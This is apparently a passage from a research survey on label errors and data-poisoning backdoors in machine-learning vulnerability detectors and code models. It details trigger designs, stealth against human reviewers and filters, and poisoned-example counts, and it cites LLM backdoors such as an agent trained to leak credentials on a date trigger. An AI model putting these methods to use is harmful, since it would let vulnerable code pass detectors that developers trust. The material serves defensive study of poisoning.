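The disagreement over Big-Vul is mostly about what counts as a correct label. Chen and colleagues accept a label only if the flaw is in the labelled function and is not spread across several. They also reject functions that the developer changed only to fit the fix. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* uses a looser rule that also accepts functions that call a vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues accept a function if it was the source of the flaw, even when the reader needs other code to see the problem, but they reject callers.

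Chen and colleagues' breakdown can be used to convert roughly from one rule to another. In their Big-Vul sample, 15.6% of the functions contained part of a flaw spread across several functions. Counting these as correct raises the share of correct labels from 25% to 41%, close to the 39% in the last column. Another 9.4% were changed to fit the fix, and adding them gives 50%, not far from the 54.3% under the loosest rule.

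Chance may explain some of the rest, because the samples are small. The percentages for Big-Vul correspond to only 32 functions, eight of them correctly labelled, so the true share of correct labels could easily be anywhere between about 13% and 42%. The judgements are also difficult. The two reviewers on Risse's team initially agreed on 82% of functions and settled the others by discussion.

The gap for Devign is harder to explain. Risse and colleagues give two reasons: the looser rule and the inclusion of functions labelled "safe", whose labels are more often right. The second reason looks mistaken, since Wang and colleagues reused the earlier Devign sample and describe it as 70 functions labelled "vulnerable". The looser rule cannot explain the whole gap either. Of the wrong labels that Risse's team found in Devign, 54% came from commits that had not fixed a vulnerability, even though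 researchers had sorted those commits by hand. In DiverseVul, where the commits come from security reports, only 3% of the wrong labels did.

If 53% of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, about 6,600 functions, or 24% of the dataset, are falsely labelled "vulnerable". That is more than the level at which González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro saw marked damage. These errors push the detector towards flagging too many functions. If the errors were random and all the "safe" labels were correct, then by the calculation above, the detector would flag any function whose true probability of being vulnerable was above about 0.28.

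Some "safe" labels are wrong, and nobody can check them by reading a sample, because it is so difficult to prove that a function has no flaw. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, instead traced later security fixes back through 22 releases of the Firefox browser to see which releases already contained the flawed code. An average release had 20 vulnerabilities that developers reported while working on the next release, and 61 more that were found only later. Someone labelling the files at the time would have missed at least three quarters of the flaws, so r was about 0.75 without any attacker.

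By the formula, a detector trained on those labels would flag nothing. However, the missed flaws were not a random selection, and with only about 20 reported vulnerabilities among 9,621 files, a threshold of one half would be a poor choice anyway. Existing errors still reduce the number of labels an attacker must change to lower recall. If 30% of the vulnerable examples are already labelled "safe", an attacker needs to relabel only 29% of the others to make a detector with the default threshold stop flagging anything.

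### What the existing errors do to detection

Accidental label errors clearly affect measured performance, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (2023) reports that these errors lowered the F1 of mainstream detectors by 20.7% on average in the worst case. Cleaning the datasets improved performance by an average of 10.4%, but Gong and Massacci point out that no independent experiment has confirmed this benefit.

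Their own experiment is a reason to be careful with such gains. They used confident learning, a method that treats a label as wrong if a trained model confidently predicts the other label. Depending on the variant, it flagged up to 38% of their 8,000 QEMU training functions as mislabelled. They thought this figure was too high to be credible, because the method relies on a good model and vulnerability detectors are not good enough.

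When they removed 2,165 of the suspects and retrained, recall rose from 47.7% to 76.5%, precision fell from 63.4% to 59.1%, and F1 rose by 12 points. The detector flagged far more code but was only slightly better at telling the two classes apart. The test set had 1,000 functions of each class, so these figures imply that the false-positive rate nearly doubled, from 28% to 53%, and that accuracy rose by less than two points. Most of the removed functions were labelled "safe", but the model scored them as vulnerable. Removing them raises the probabilities of vulnerability that the model learns, which is the reverse of the label-flipping attack.

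Wrong labels in the test set distort the results too. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* found that detectors' precision was between 29% and 80% lower on corrected labels than on the original ones, depending on the dataset.

### Flips concentrated on one weakness or project

An attacker can seriously weaken detection of one group of functions by changing far fewer labels. The threshold calculation applies separately to any group that the model can tell apart from the rest, so relabelling half of the vulnerable examples in one group can be enough to stop the detector flagging that group. Detection in other code may be unaffected.

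An attack that hides one type of weakness might barely lower a detector's overall recall. Chen and colleagues give test results for 37 types. Their CodeT5 detector found 20 of the 49 test functions with a classic buffer overflow, in which a program copies input without checking its size. Over all 37 types, it found 676 of 2,391, counting a function once for each type it belongs to. If an attack made it miss every classic overflow, recall for that type would fall from 41% to zero, but recall over all types would fall only from 28.3% to 27.4%.

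Classic overflows were 2.29% of the vulnerable training examples. Half of them would be about 0.06% of all examples in a dataset with DiverseVul's class balance, which is hundreds of times less than the 20% in the experiment by González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro. Weakening the detection of overflows would probably take more than that, because several other weakness types also involve writing past the end of a buffer, and their correctly labelled examples would help the detector keep recognising overflows.

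A maintainer could also easily mistake the damage for ordinary weakness. The same detector found 39% of the functions in a broad category of memory-buffer errors but only 18% of those that use memory after the program has released it. It missed every example of some rarer types, mostly because the test set contained only a few of them. Without earlier figures for each type, a maintainer who saw a low score would have no reason to suspect an attack.

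Individual projects may be even easier to target. When Chen and colleagues tested CodeT5 Small on projects that were missing from its training data, F1 fell from 49% to 9.4%. They suspect that the models learn patterns specific to particular projects instead of general signs of a flaw. If so, relabelling one project's vulnerable functions would mainly harm detection in that project and would barely change the score on a test set drawn from hundreds of projects. Accidental labelling errors already cluster by project. In Big-Vul, many of the commits from Chromium and Android were unrelated to fixing a vulnerability.

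## How does a backdoor make a detector pass chosen vulnerable code?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a harmless pattern, called a trigger, to some vulnerable training examples and labels them "safe". The trigger is chosen to be something that almost never appears in ordinary code. Once a developer has trained a detector on this data, the attacker can add the trigger to other vulnerable code and expect the detector to pass it. Relabelling alone can stop a detector flagging a group of functions only if that group already exists in the data, whereas adding a trigger creates a new group.

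### How the model learns the trigger

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, define a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation t makes a small change to a piece of code x, and the target operation r replaces the correct answer y with the one the attacker wants. For a detector, t adds the pattern and r always gives "safe". The backdoor's success rate is the probability, for a randomly chosen example, that

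f(t(x)) = r(y)

where f is the trained model.

The attacker doesn't need any control over the training itself. (Chen and colleagues, in their review of research on the security of code models, use a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks in which they do have it.) The developer still minimises a sum of losses, as in the Devign formula, but the sum now includes the poisoned examples. Leaving out the penalty term, it is

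Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(t(cⱼ)), 0)

The first part covers the clean examples and the second covers the poisoned ones, where 0 means "safe". A model can make both parts small by classifying ordinary code as before and labeling code that contains the trigger as safe.

Training tends to teach the model that the trigger means "safe" because nothing in the data contradicts that link. Suppose the model gives a poisoned example a probability q of being safe. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with the usual loss function, the correction towards "safe" is proportional to 1 − q. If q is 0.3, the correction is large and changes how the model treats everything in the function that influenced the prediction, including ordinary code such as an unchecked copy. But many clean functions with similar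 code are labelled "vulnerable", and training on them counteracts the change for that code. No example counteracts the change for the trigger. After enough corrections, the trigger alone brings q close to 1, and the corrections shrink to almost nothing.

The threshold calculation for label flipping gives the same result. If the trigger is rare enough, no clean vulnerable function contains it, so every training function with the trigger is labeled "safe" and the model learns a probability of vulnerability near zero for such functions. If some clean vulnerable functions do contain the trigger, the attacker's poisoned functions only have to outnumber them.

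Ye and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut that the model learns in place of the complex features of real code. Vulnerability detectors probably learn those features poorly even without poisoning, which would make the shortcut easier to teach them. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, built a set of 26,200 C functions from Devign, half of them vulnerable and half the repaired versions of the same functions. Six leading detectors, trained in the usual way, did worse on average than random guessing at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

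The same study also suggests that detectors readily pick up superficial patterns. Harmless edits to the test functions, such as renaming variables, lowered the detectors' scores. When Risse and Böhme made the same kind of edit to the training functions, the detectors recovered about two thirds of the loss. When they made a different kind of edit to the training functions, the scores fell even further. The detectors had apparently adapted to one particular edit instead of learning to ignore edits in general. An attacker relies on the same tendency, but pairs the edit with a label.

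### Why ordinary tests miss it

A developer normally tests a detector on functions that don't contain the trigger, and a backdoored model behaves much like a clean one on those functions. A test set with trusted labels can expose label flipping, because the detector's recall falls on functions confirmed to be vulnerable, but a backdoor may leave that recall unchanged.

Test data from the same poisoned source is even less helpful, because its labels mark triggered functions as safe, so the model is scored as correct whenever it passes one. Suppose a detector matches the labels on 63% of clean functions and 99% of triggered ones. If 2% of the test set is poisoned, its measured accuracy will be 63.7%, slightly higher than without the attack.

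The developer could find the backdoor by testing the same vulnerable functions with and without the trigger, but would first have to know or guess the trigger. The attacker therefore wants a pattern that other programmers don't use. If other programmers often used it, some of their vulnerable code would also pass, and the drop in recall might reveal the attack.

### How triggers became harder to notice

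Researchers first showed backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger might be a small emblem on a picture of a stop sign. Triggers are harder to add to source code, because a random change will often stop it compiling. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore used dead code, meaning code that never runs or has no effect on the result. They tried fixed triggers, which add the same dead statement to every poisoned example, and grammatical triggers, which generate a different statement each time from a set of rules. A typical statement prints a message if a random number between 0 and 1 is negative.

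A compiler removes some dead code but can't detect all of it. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that even a leading C compiler at its highest optimisation setting failed to establish that the sine of a number is never below −2. They tested models that predict a function's name from its body, not vulnerability detectors, and both kinds of trigger worked almost every time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, did attack vulnerability detectors. Their attack, CodePoisoner, has four ways of making a trigger:

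- giving a variable or function a name that the attacker has chosen
- replacing a number with a longer expression that has the same value
- inserting dead code, such as a variable that the program never uses
- inserting a snippet that a small language model has written to fit the code before it

The generated snippets differ from one function to the next, so the detector has to learn general traits of the language model's code. The variation also makes the poisoned examples harder to find, because someone who discovers one can't find the others by searching for the same text.

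The CodePoisoner study also tested whether people would notice the triggers. Ten computer science students rated how natural each example looked on a scale from −1 to 1, with about 30 seconds for each. Clean code scored 0.852 on average, code with a renamed identifier 0.836, and code with an inserted dead statement 0.747. None of the triggers appeared in a sample of 500 clean functions.

The triggers are less certain to work in code that has to run. Li and colleagues checked that the altered code was "compilable" using a tool that only parses it, so a generated snippet could call a function that doesn't exist and still pass. They also allowed snippets to change what the code does, which is reasonable for training examples because nobody runs them, but the attacker later has to add a trigger to a working program without breaking it. Even edits designed to preserve a program's behaviour often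 change it. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 published edits of this kind and found that 23 of them changed behaviour.

A year after CodePoisoner, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presented AFRAIDOOR, which adapts the trigger to each function by only renaming variables. The attacker trains a small separate model on clean data and uses it to find names that push that model's output towards the answer the attacker wants. These names differ between functions, but they have enough in common for the victim's model to associate them with that answer.

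Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data for three pre-trained models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5. They compared AFRAIDOOR with the two kinds of dead code on two Python tasks, describing a function in English and predicting its name. The success rates below are averages over the models and tasks. The "filter" is a standard defence that discards examples that look unusual in the model's internal representation.

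| Trigger | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Poisoned examples that people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dead code each time | 100% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 100% | 12.1% | 88.9% |
| Variable names adapted to each function | 96.9% | 85.0% | 4.5% |

The last column comes from three software engineers, who each reviewed 375 examples for every kind of trigger. One noticed that an error-handling statement had appeared three times and used the editor's search function to find the rest. AFRAIDOOR has no repeated text to search for. The engineers took about two hours on average with AFRAIDOOR, compared with 44 minutes for the fixed trigger, and nearly everything they marked as suspicious was clean. Three people is a small sample, but the gap is so wide that a larger study would probably find one too. Ye and colleagues later used rare coding styles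 as triggers instead.

The AFRAIDOOR experiments don't show how well the attack would work on a vulnerability detector. It might well work, since CodeBERT can learn many kinds of trigger, but the result would be harder to interpret. AFRAIDOOR picks variable names that already push a clean model towards the attacker's answer. Such names are very unlikely to make a clean model that describes functions in English produce the attacker's exact sentence. But a detector has only two possible answers, so suitable names could easily change its answer without any poisoning.

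### Backdoors from labels alone

All of these attacks require the attacker to change the code in the training set. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted a backdoor in image classifiers by changing only the labels. Their method, FLIP, first trains a model on poisoned images that contain the trigger and records how its parameters change. It then searches for labels that would make training on the clean images change the parameters in nearly the same way. The attacker submits these labels for the clean images.

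On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, FLIP changed 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total. The trained model gave the attacker's answer for 99.4% of images with the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent attack on code. Such an attack would matter because someone who files a false vulnerability record can influence labels without controlling any code. The method may not transfer easily from images. A clean picture can partly resemble a faint visual pattern, so false labels on such pictures can teach the model to respond to that pattern, whereas a rare variable name is either in a function or not. An attacker who controlled only labels might do better to choose a pattern that some training functions already contain and relabel the vulnerable ones as safe. This is the same as flipping the labels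 of one small group, and the pattern would have to be common enough for the model to learn from it.

### CodePoisoner's results on Devign

For vulnerability detection, Li and colleagues used the standard version of Devign and poisoned 2% of its training set, about 437 functions. They attacked CodeBERT and TextCNN, an older, simpler network that they trained from scratch, and averaged the results of three runs. For comparison, they included BadNet, an attack, adapted from earlier research, that inserts a meaningless word at a random place.

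| Attack | TextCNN accuracy | TextCNN attack success | CodeBERT accuracy | CodeBERT attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.21% | 0% | 63.07% | 0% |
| BadNet | 59.52% | 79.48% | 62.59% | 72.30% |
| Renamed identifier | 59.85% | 100% | 62.79% | 99.80% |
| Rewritten constant | 59.59% | 94.27% | 63.75% | 94.13% |
| Dead code | 60.14% | 99.84% | 63.07% | 99.42% |
| Generated snippet | 59.62% | 89.38% | 62.96% | 98.25% |

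BadNet is an impractical attack because none of the code it altered could be parsed. CodePoisoner's own triggers succeeded 89% to 100% of the time, averaging 96.9% for detection. The 98.3% in the paper's abstract also covers two other tasks.

None of CodePoisoner's triggers changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points, or about 19 of the 2,732 test functions, and one raised it. With a test set this small, the accuracy figures are uncertain by about 0.9 points, so a developer comparing them would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Li and colleagues also built a defence, CodeDetector, to search for the triggers.

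### What a success rate of 98% means

These success rates are easy to misread, partly because the detectors were weak even before the attack. TextCNN was only six percentage points more accurate than a program that labels all code "safe", and CodeBERT only nine. The attack therefore made the models ignore a signal they could barely use.

Li and colleagues measured the success rate only on functions that the poisoned model flagged without the trigger. They added the trigger to all of these functions and counted how many the model then passed. Suppose an attacker has 100 vulnerable functions and the detector has a recall of 60%, so it flags 60 and misses 40 without the trigger. At a success rate of 98%, the trigger gets about 59 of the 60 past the detector. If the other 40 still pass, about 99 functions get through in total, but the trigger made the difference for only about 59 of them.

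The functions the detector flagged also include false alarms. With Devign's class balance, there would be about 118 safe functions for every 100 vulnerable ones. If the detector's overall accuracy is 63%, it wrongly flags about 41 of those safe functions. Roughly 40% of the functions used to calculate the success rate would then be safe code, which an attacker has no need to hide.

This makes little difference when success is close to 100%. At 98%, only two of the 101 flagged functions fail to pass, so the rate for vulnerable functions can't be much below 97%. At 89%, the lowest result for CodePoisoner, 11 fail. If all 11 were vulnerable, the success rate for vulnerable functions would be only 82%.

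A more serious problem is that the trigger may work on a detector that nobody has poisoned. The table's 0% success rate for clean models looks like a placeholder, not a measurement. Adding almost any text to a function can change a weak detector's prediction. Hort and colleagues checked that 16 edits were harmless, applied them to the Devign test set, and ran two unpoisoned detectors on the edited code. The prediction changed in 49% of cases, and in 25% it went from "vulnerable" to "safe".

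If the detectors originally flagged about half of the functions, then around half of those passed after a single harmless edit, which is close to what would happen if the new prediction were unrelated to the old one. This rate is so high that the way the edited code was prepared for the models may be partly responsible, and the result should not be applied directly to CodeBERT.

Lee and colleagues provide a better comparison. They trained a clean CodeBERT on Devign, which reached 63.10% accuracy, almost the same as in the CodePoisoner experiment. They then added several kinds of trigger, adapted from earlier attacks, to the vulnerable test functions. They also call their measure the attack success rate, but it is the share of all vulnerable functions that pass with the trigger, including those the detector would have missed without it.

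| Trigger | Vulnerable functions that the clean CodeBERT passed |
|---|---|
| Assertion that is always true | 50.8% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 55.8% |
| Fixed dead code | 56.7% |
| Rewritten constant | 58.1% |
| Renamed function | 63.4% |

More than half of the vulnerable functions passed although the model had never been trained on a poisoned example. Combining the figure for fixed dead code with the invented detector above gives a rough idea of what poisoning adds:

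| Of 100 vulnerable functions | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or poisoned detector, no trigger | 60 | 40 |
| Clean detector, trigger added | 43 | 57 |
| Poisoned detector, trigger added | 1 | 99 |

By this estimate, 42 of the 99 functions that pass do so because of the poisoning. Another 17 would have passed a clean detector because of the trigger, and the other 40 would have passed a clean detector even without the trigger. The exact split depends on the detector's real recall, but a paper that reports only the 98% omits the split entirely. Every experiment that counts successes on Devign should therefore also test a clean model with the same trigger.

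None of these experiments measures the attack's success on confirmed flaws, either. Many of Devign's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, so many of the functions counted as successful attacks probably had no flaw.

The main benefit of a backdoor on a detector this weak is reliability. Without poisoning anything, an attacker could try several harmless edits to the vulnerable code on a similar public model and use one that worked, but they couldn't be sure it would also work on the victim's detector. With a backdoor, almost any vulnerable function should pass on the first attempt.

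Clone detection, the task of deciding whether two functions do the same thing, provides better evidence for the mechanism. Models are much more accurate at this task, and the clean CodeBERT that Lee and colleagues trained wrongly rejected only about 8% of matching pairs with a trigger added. Using CodePoisoner's triggers on the same task and model, Li and colleagues had success rates between 96% and 100%, again after poisoning 2% of the data. Ordinary mistakes can't account for much of that, so a backdoor can override a model that has learned its task well. Nobody has run the experiment on an accurate vulnerability detector, so we don't know whether a backdoor would do the same to one.

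## How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need?

The CodePoisoner attacks used about 437 poisoned functions, or 2% of Devign's training set. Backdoors in other experiments were planted with from nine to more than a thousand examples. The number depends mainly on how rare the trigger is in clean code, how the developer trains the model, and what the attacker wants the model to do. The size of the training set often matters less, so a poisoning rate on its own can be misleading.

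### Rare ways of writing ordinary code

Ye and colleagues used coding style as the trigger. A C programmer can usually write the same step in several ways, such as `i++`, `i = i + 1` or `i += 1`, without changing how the program behaves. They listed 25 such patterns in nine groups, including names, loops and variable declarations. To poison a function, their tool replaces each use of a common pattern with a rarer one from the same group. This rewriting adds no dead statement that a compiler could remove.

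They trained CodeBERT on Devign at three poisoning rates and compared these triggers with three older kinds. The table shows the attack success rates and the number of functions each poisoning rate represents.

| Trigger | 1% (219 functions) | 5% (1,093) | 10% (2,185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare coding style | 70.46% | 93.17% | 95.50% |
| Variable names adapted to each function | 88.41% | 100% | 100% |
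| The same fragment added to names | 99.66% | 100% | 100% |
| The same dead code each time | 99.78% | 99.70% | 99.70% |

The two fixed triggers already work almost every time with 219 poisoned functions, so fewer must be enough for them. The less conspicuous coding-style trigger needs up to five times as many to work more than 90% of the time. Even with 2,185 functions poisoned using that trigger, the detector's accuracy on clean code fell only from 63.6% to 63.0%.

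Some coding styles work much better as triggers than others. In a separate test at a 1% poisoning rate, one way of writing increments succeeded 6% of the time, while starting names with an underscore succeeded 96% of the time. At 10%, all eight styles in that test succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. More poisoned examples can therefore make up for a trigger that the model learns slowly.

The figures at 1% are not very reliable. Ye and colleagues report another experiment with the same eight styles at the same rate, and all eight succeeded more often in it. The increment style, for instance, succeeded 29% of the time instead of 6%. They don't explain the difference.

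The higher figures probably include many of the detector's ordinary mistakes. In that second experiment, styles that CodeBERT had barely learned succeeded 25% to 43% of the time on Devign. On clone detection, which CodeBERT does much better, the triggers it had failed to learn succeeded at most 4% of the time. Perhaps a quarter of the Devign functions would have passed without any poisoning. If the same was true of the main experiment, the poisoning accounts for about 45 of the 70 percentage points at the 1% rate.

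### What makes a trigger easy to learn

Ye and colleagues propose two ways to predict whether a trigger will work. One is prevalence, the share of clean functions that already contain the pattern. An attacker can estimate this from public code without seeing the victim's dataset. In a large public collection of C code, 1.5% of examples had names that start with an underscore, and 88% declared a variable in one statement and gave it a value in another. When a pattern appeared in 60% of the clean training functions, the attack's average success rate fell below 50%.

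A calculation like the one for label flipping shows why prevalence matters. Suppose the clean training set has V vulnerable functions and S safe ones, and a share c of each contains the pattern. The attacker adds k functions that contain the pattern and carry the label "safe". Among all the training functions with the pattern, the share labelled "vulnerable" is then

cV / (cV + cS + k)

For Devign, V is 10,018 and S is 11,836, which gives these shares:

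| Clean functions with the pattern | k = 219 | k = 1,093 | k = 2,185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 38% | 23% | 15% |
| 20% | 44% | 37% | 31% |

Without poisoning, the share is 46% for any pattern that occurs. If the pattern never occurs in clean code, such as a dead statement the attacker invented, the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the link between the pattern and the label. But if a fifth of clean functions contain the pattern, adding 219 poisoned functions barely changes that link.

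Rarity alone does not make a trigger effective, though. Increments written as `i += 1` were rarer than the underscore, appearing in fewer than 0.5% of the C examples. Yet at a 1% poisoning rate, the increment trigger succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 96% for the underscore in the same test. One likely reason is that a function contains many names but only a few increments, so the underscore appears more often in each poisoned example.

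The other predictor, trigger sensitivity, measures how quickly the model learns the poisoned examples. The attacker trains a similar model for a few passes through the data and calculates

(L₁ − Lₖ) / L₁

where L₁ is the average loss on the poisoned examples after the first pass and Lₖ is the average after pass k, with k equal to 2 or 3. (This k is unrelated to the number of poisoned functions above.) A value of 0.5 means that the loss has halved since the first pass. Across 15 triggers on Devign, the correlation between this measure and the success rate was 0.79. Fixed dead code scored 0.68 and the underscore 0.32, while more than half of the triggers scored 0.05 or less.

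The correlation is expected, because the loss on poisoned examples already reflects how far the model has learned the backdoor. It is imperfect, since two triggers that both scored 0.11 succeeded 85% and 26% of the time. An attacker can still use the score from a short training run on a public model to discard weak triggers before trying to plant any examples.

Combining two styles can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. At the 1% poisoning rate, the increment style succeeded 6% of the time and a loop style 32%, but the two together succeeded 75% of the time. Few clean functions contain both styles, so the combination is rarer than either alone. At 10%, where each style worked well alone, the combination did slightly worse than either.

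### Is it the share or the number that matters?

Experiments that always use the whole Devign training set can't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their percentage, because 1% is always 219 functions. To separate the two, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples the same.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this with general language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, as is normal, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

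The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger string and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). Souly and colleagues tested each model by measuring the perplexity of its output, which is higher when the text is less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

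The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The success of a backdoor that switched the output from English to German also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. This result is more relevant to vulnerability detectors because developers usually build them by fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

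Both triggers were strings that almost never occur in ordinary text, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. More complicated behaviours can require more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to upload the user's credentials whenever the date in its instructions was in 2026. They ran 161 experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

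No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 made up almost half of the data in some runs. Success became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so they could easily have missed a gradual weakening as it increased. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs on the same mixture of data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

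A large number of poisoned examples can also make the backdoor easier to discover. Of the 27 models with an installed backdoor that were trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, 20 tried to upload credentials on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with five of the other 36 backdoored models.

### Twenty examples in a large dataset

The smallest numbers of poisoned examples for code models come from summarisation, the task of describing a function in English. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, made three models produce a fixed, harmless-sounding sentence whenever a trigger appeared in Java code. They used 20 poisoned functions in one set of experiments because half of the repositories in their dataset contribute at least 20 functions, so an attacker who owned one such repository could supply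 all 20.

With 20 poisoned functions in a training set of 300,000, the backdoor attack succeeded 82.9% of the time on CodeT5 when every poisoned function contained the same dead code. This was the highest success rate. The same attack succeeded 61.1% of the time on CodeT5+, a later version, and never on the third model, PLBART. When a language model wrote a separate trigger for each function, the attack on CodeT5 succeeded less than 2% of the time.

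The backdoor almost disappeared when the models were trained on the full set of 454,451 functions. CodeT5's success rate with the fixed trigger fell from 82.9% to 2.2%, and the highest rate for any trigger and model was 14.1%. An attacker could hardly rely on this backdoor, though the abstract describes it as successful.

Clean data can therefore dilute a small attack, but the poisoning rate doesn't predict the result well either. One poisoned function in 10,000 had no effect on CodeT5 or CodeT5+, while 20 in 200,000, the same rate, worked with all three kinds of trigger. With nine in 10,000, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in most combinations of trigger and model. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples.

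Backdoor success also depends on batch size. A model normally processes its training examples in batches and adjusts itself once per batch, using the average correction, so a single poisoned example in a batch of 32 contributes only a small part of the adjustment. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average attack success fell from over 80% with one example per batch to under 5% with 32. Wang and colleagues used one example per batch for the dataset-size experiments, so their 82.9% comes from a setting that favours the attacker. Larger batches also made the models worse at summarising, and PLBART almost stopped working with batches of 32.

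More training can weaken a backdoor when very few examples are poisoned. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, CodeT5+ responded to the fixed trigger over 90% of the time after four passes through the data, but about 25% of the time after ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model began to memorise the five functions as a whole instead of learning the trigger they shared.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation for why the share of poisoned data matters so little. It analyses how strong a trigger must be in a network with a single artificial neuron when a share π of the training data is poisoned. If the network can't learn new features from the data, the required strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2) as the share falls. If it can, the required strength grows more slowly, in proportion to π^(−1/4), because the network learns to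 detect the trigger.

If the poisoned share falls to one ten-thousandth of its original value, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger in the first case but only ten times stronger in the second. Clean data still dilutes the attack, but slowly, which fits the results for both gibberish and summaries. A real code model is far more complicated, so these exact rates may not apply to it.

For vulnerability detectors, the number probably depends on whether the trigger occurs in clean code. If it never does, an attacker may need roughly the same number of poisoned functions for a dataset of any ordinary size, because additional clean functions don't contradict the trigger. If it does, the number has to grow with the dataset. By the formula above, if the trigger is a coding style found in 0.5% of functions, an attacker would need about 2,190 poisoned functions in a dataset ten times the size of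 Devign to match the effect of 219 in Devign.

It is less clear whether 20 functions could plant a backdoor in a detector. They would be only 0.24% of a dataset like CleanVul, and an attacker with a single repository might be able to supply them. But each poisoned example probably teaches a detector less than it teaches a summariser, because a summariser learns a whole sentence from it, while a detector learns only a yes-or-no label that about half of Devign's functions have anyway.

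### Why weakening detection overall takes more

Backdoors have worked with a few hundred poisoned functions or fewer, but in the label-flipping experiments on older classifiers, detection worsened markedly only when more than 20% of the data was mislabelled. The difference comes from how many correctly labelled examples contradict the poisoned ones.

An attacker who relabels functions has to outweigh the similar functions still labelled "vulnerable", and a larger dataset contains more of them. Relabelling half of the vulnerable functions takes 5,009 changes in Devign and would take about 10,000 in a dataset twice the size.

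The formula for triggers also applies to attacks without a trigger. To halve the share of "vulnerable" labels among functions with a pattern, the attacker must add as many poisoned functions as there are clean functions with that pattern. For a pattern in 0.5% of Devign's training functions, that is 109. An attacker who adds false "safe" examples without a trigger is in effect using a pattern that every function contains, so the number rises to 21,854, the size of the training set. Relabelling existing functions takes fewer changes than adding new ones, but still thousands.

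A backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples than an attack that lowers recall generally, but it is useful in fewer cases. It helps only someone who can put the trigger into the vulnerable code, whereas a general loss of recall lets through flaws that other people introduced by accident. An attacker who wants to exploit existing flaws in someone else's project would gain little from a backdoor unless that code already contains the trigger.

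### What this implies for general language models

To plant a backdoor in a general language model that reviews code, an attacker would have to poison its pretraining text or the data its developer used in later training. The gibberish result is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest. Web-scale training data also gives an attacker more places to publish poisoned documents.

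The largest model for which Ye and colleagues report vulnerability detection results is StarCoder, with 3 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 10%, attacks triggered by rare coding styles succeeded 96.5% of the time, and those triggered by fixed dead code succeeded 99.9% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that a larger model offers no protection, but they don't report StarCoder results at lower poisoning rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model needs fewer poisoned examples. StarCoder was also no better a detector than CodeBERT, with a clean accuracy of 61.0%, so the result provides little evidence about models that detect vulnerabilities well.

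Experiments on larger models have mostly tested writing or repairing code. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) write code that lets an attacker run commands remotely. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. She fine-tuned the model herself, so the examples did not have to get past another developer's data selection. The article mentions neither a trigger nor the amount of clean data, and the test did not measure whether the model could still recognise vulnerable code.

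The experiment closest to code review tested code repair. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models, the largest with 117 billion parameters, to add a harmless logging line only when they fixed code from the Linux kernel. Most runs used 2,500 training examples, of which 802 were poisoned. On 941 test prompts, every model added the line to all of its kernel fixes and to none of its other fixes.

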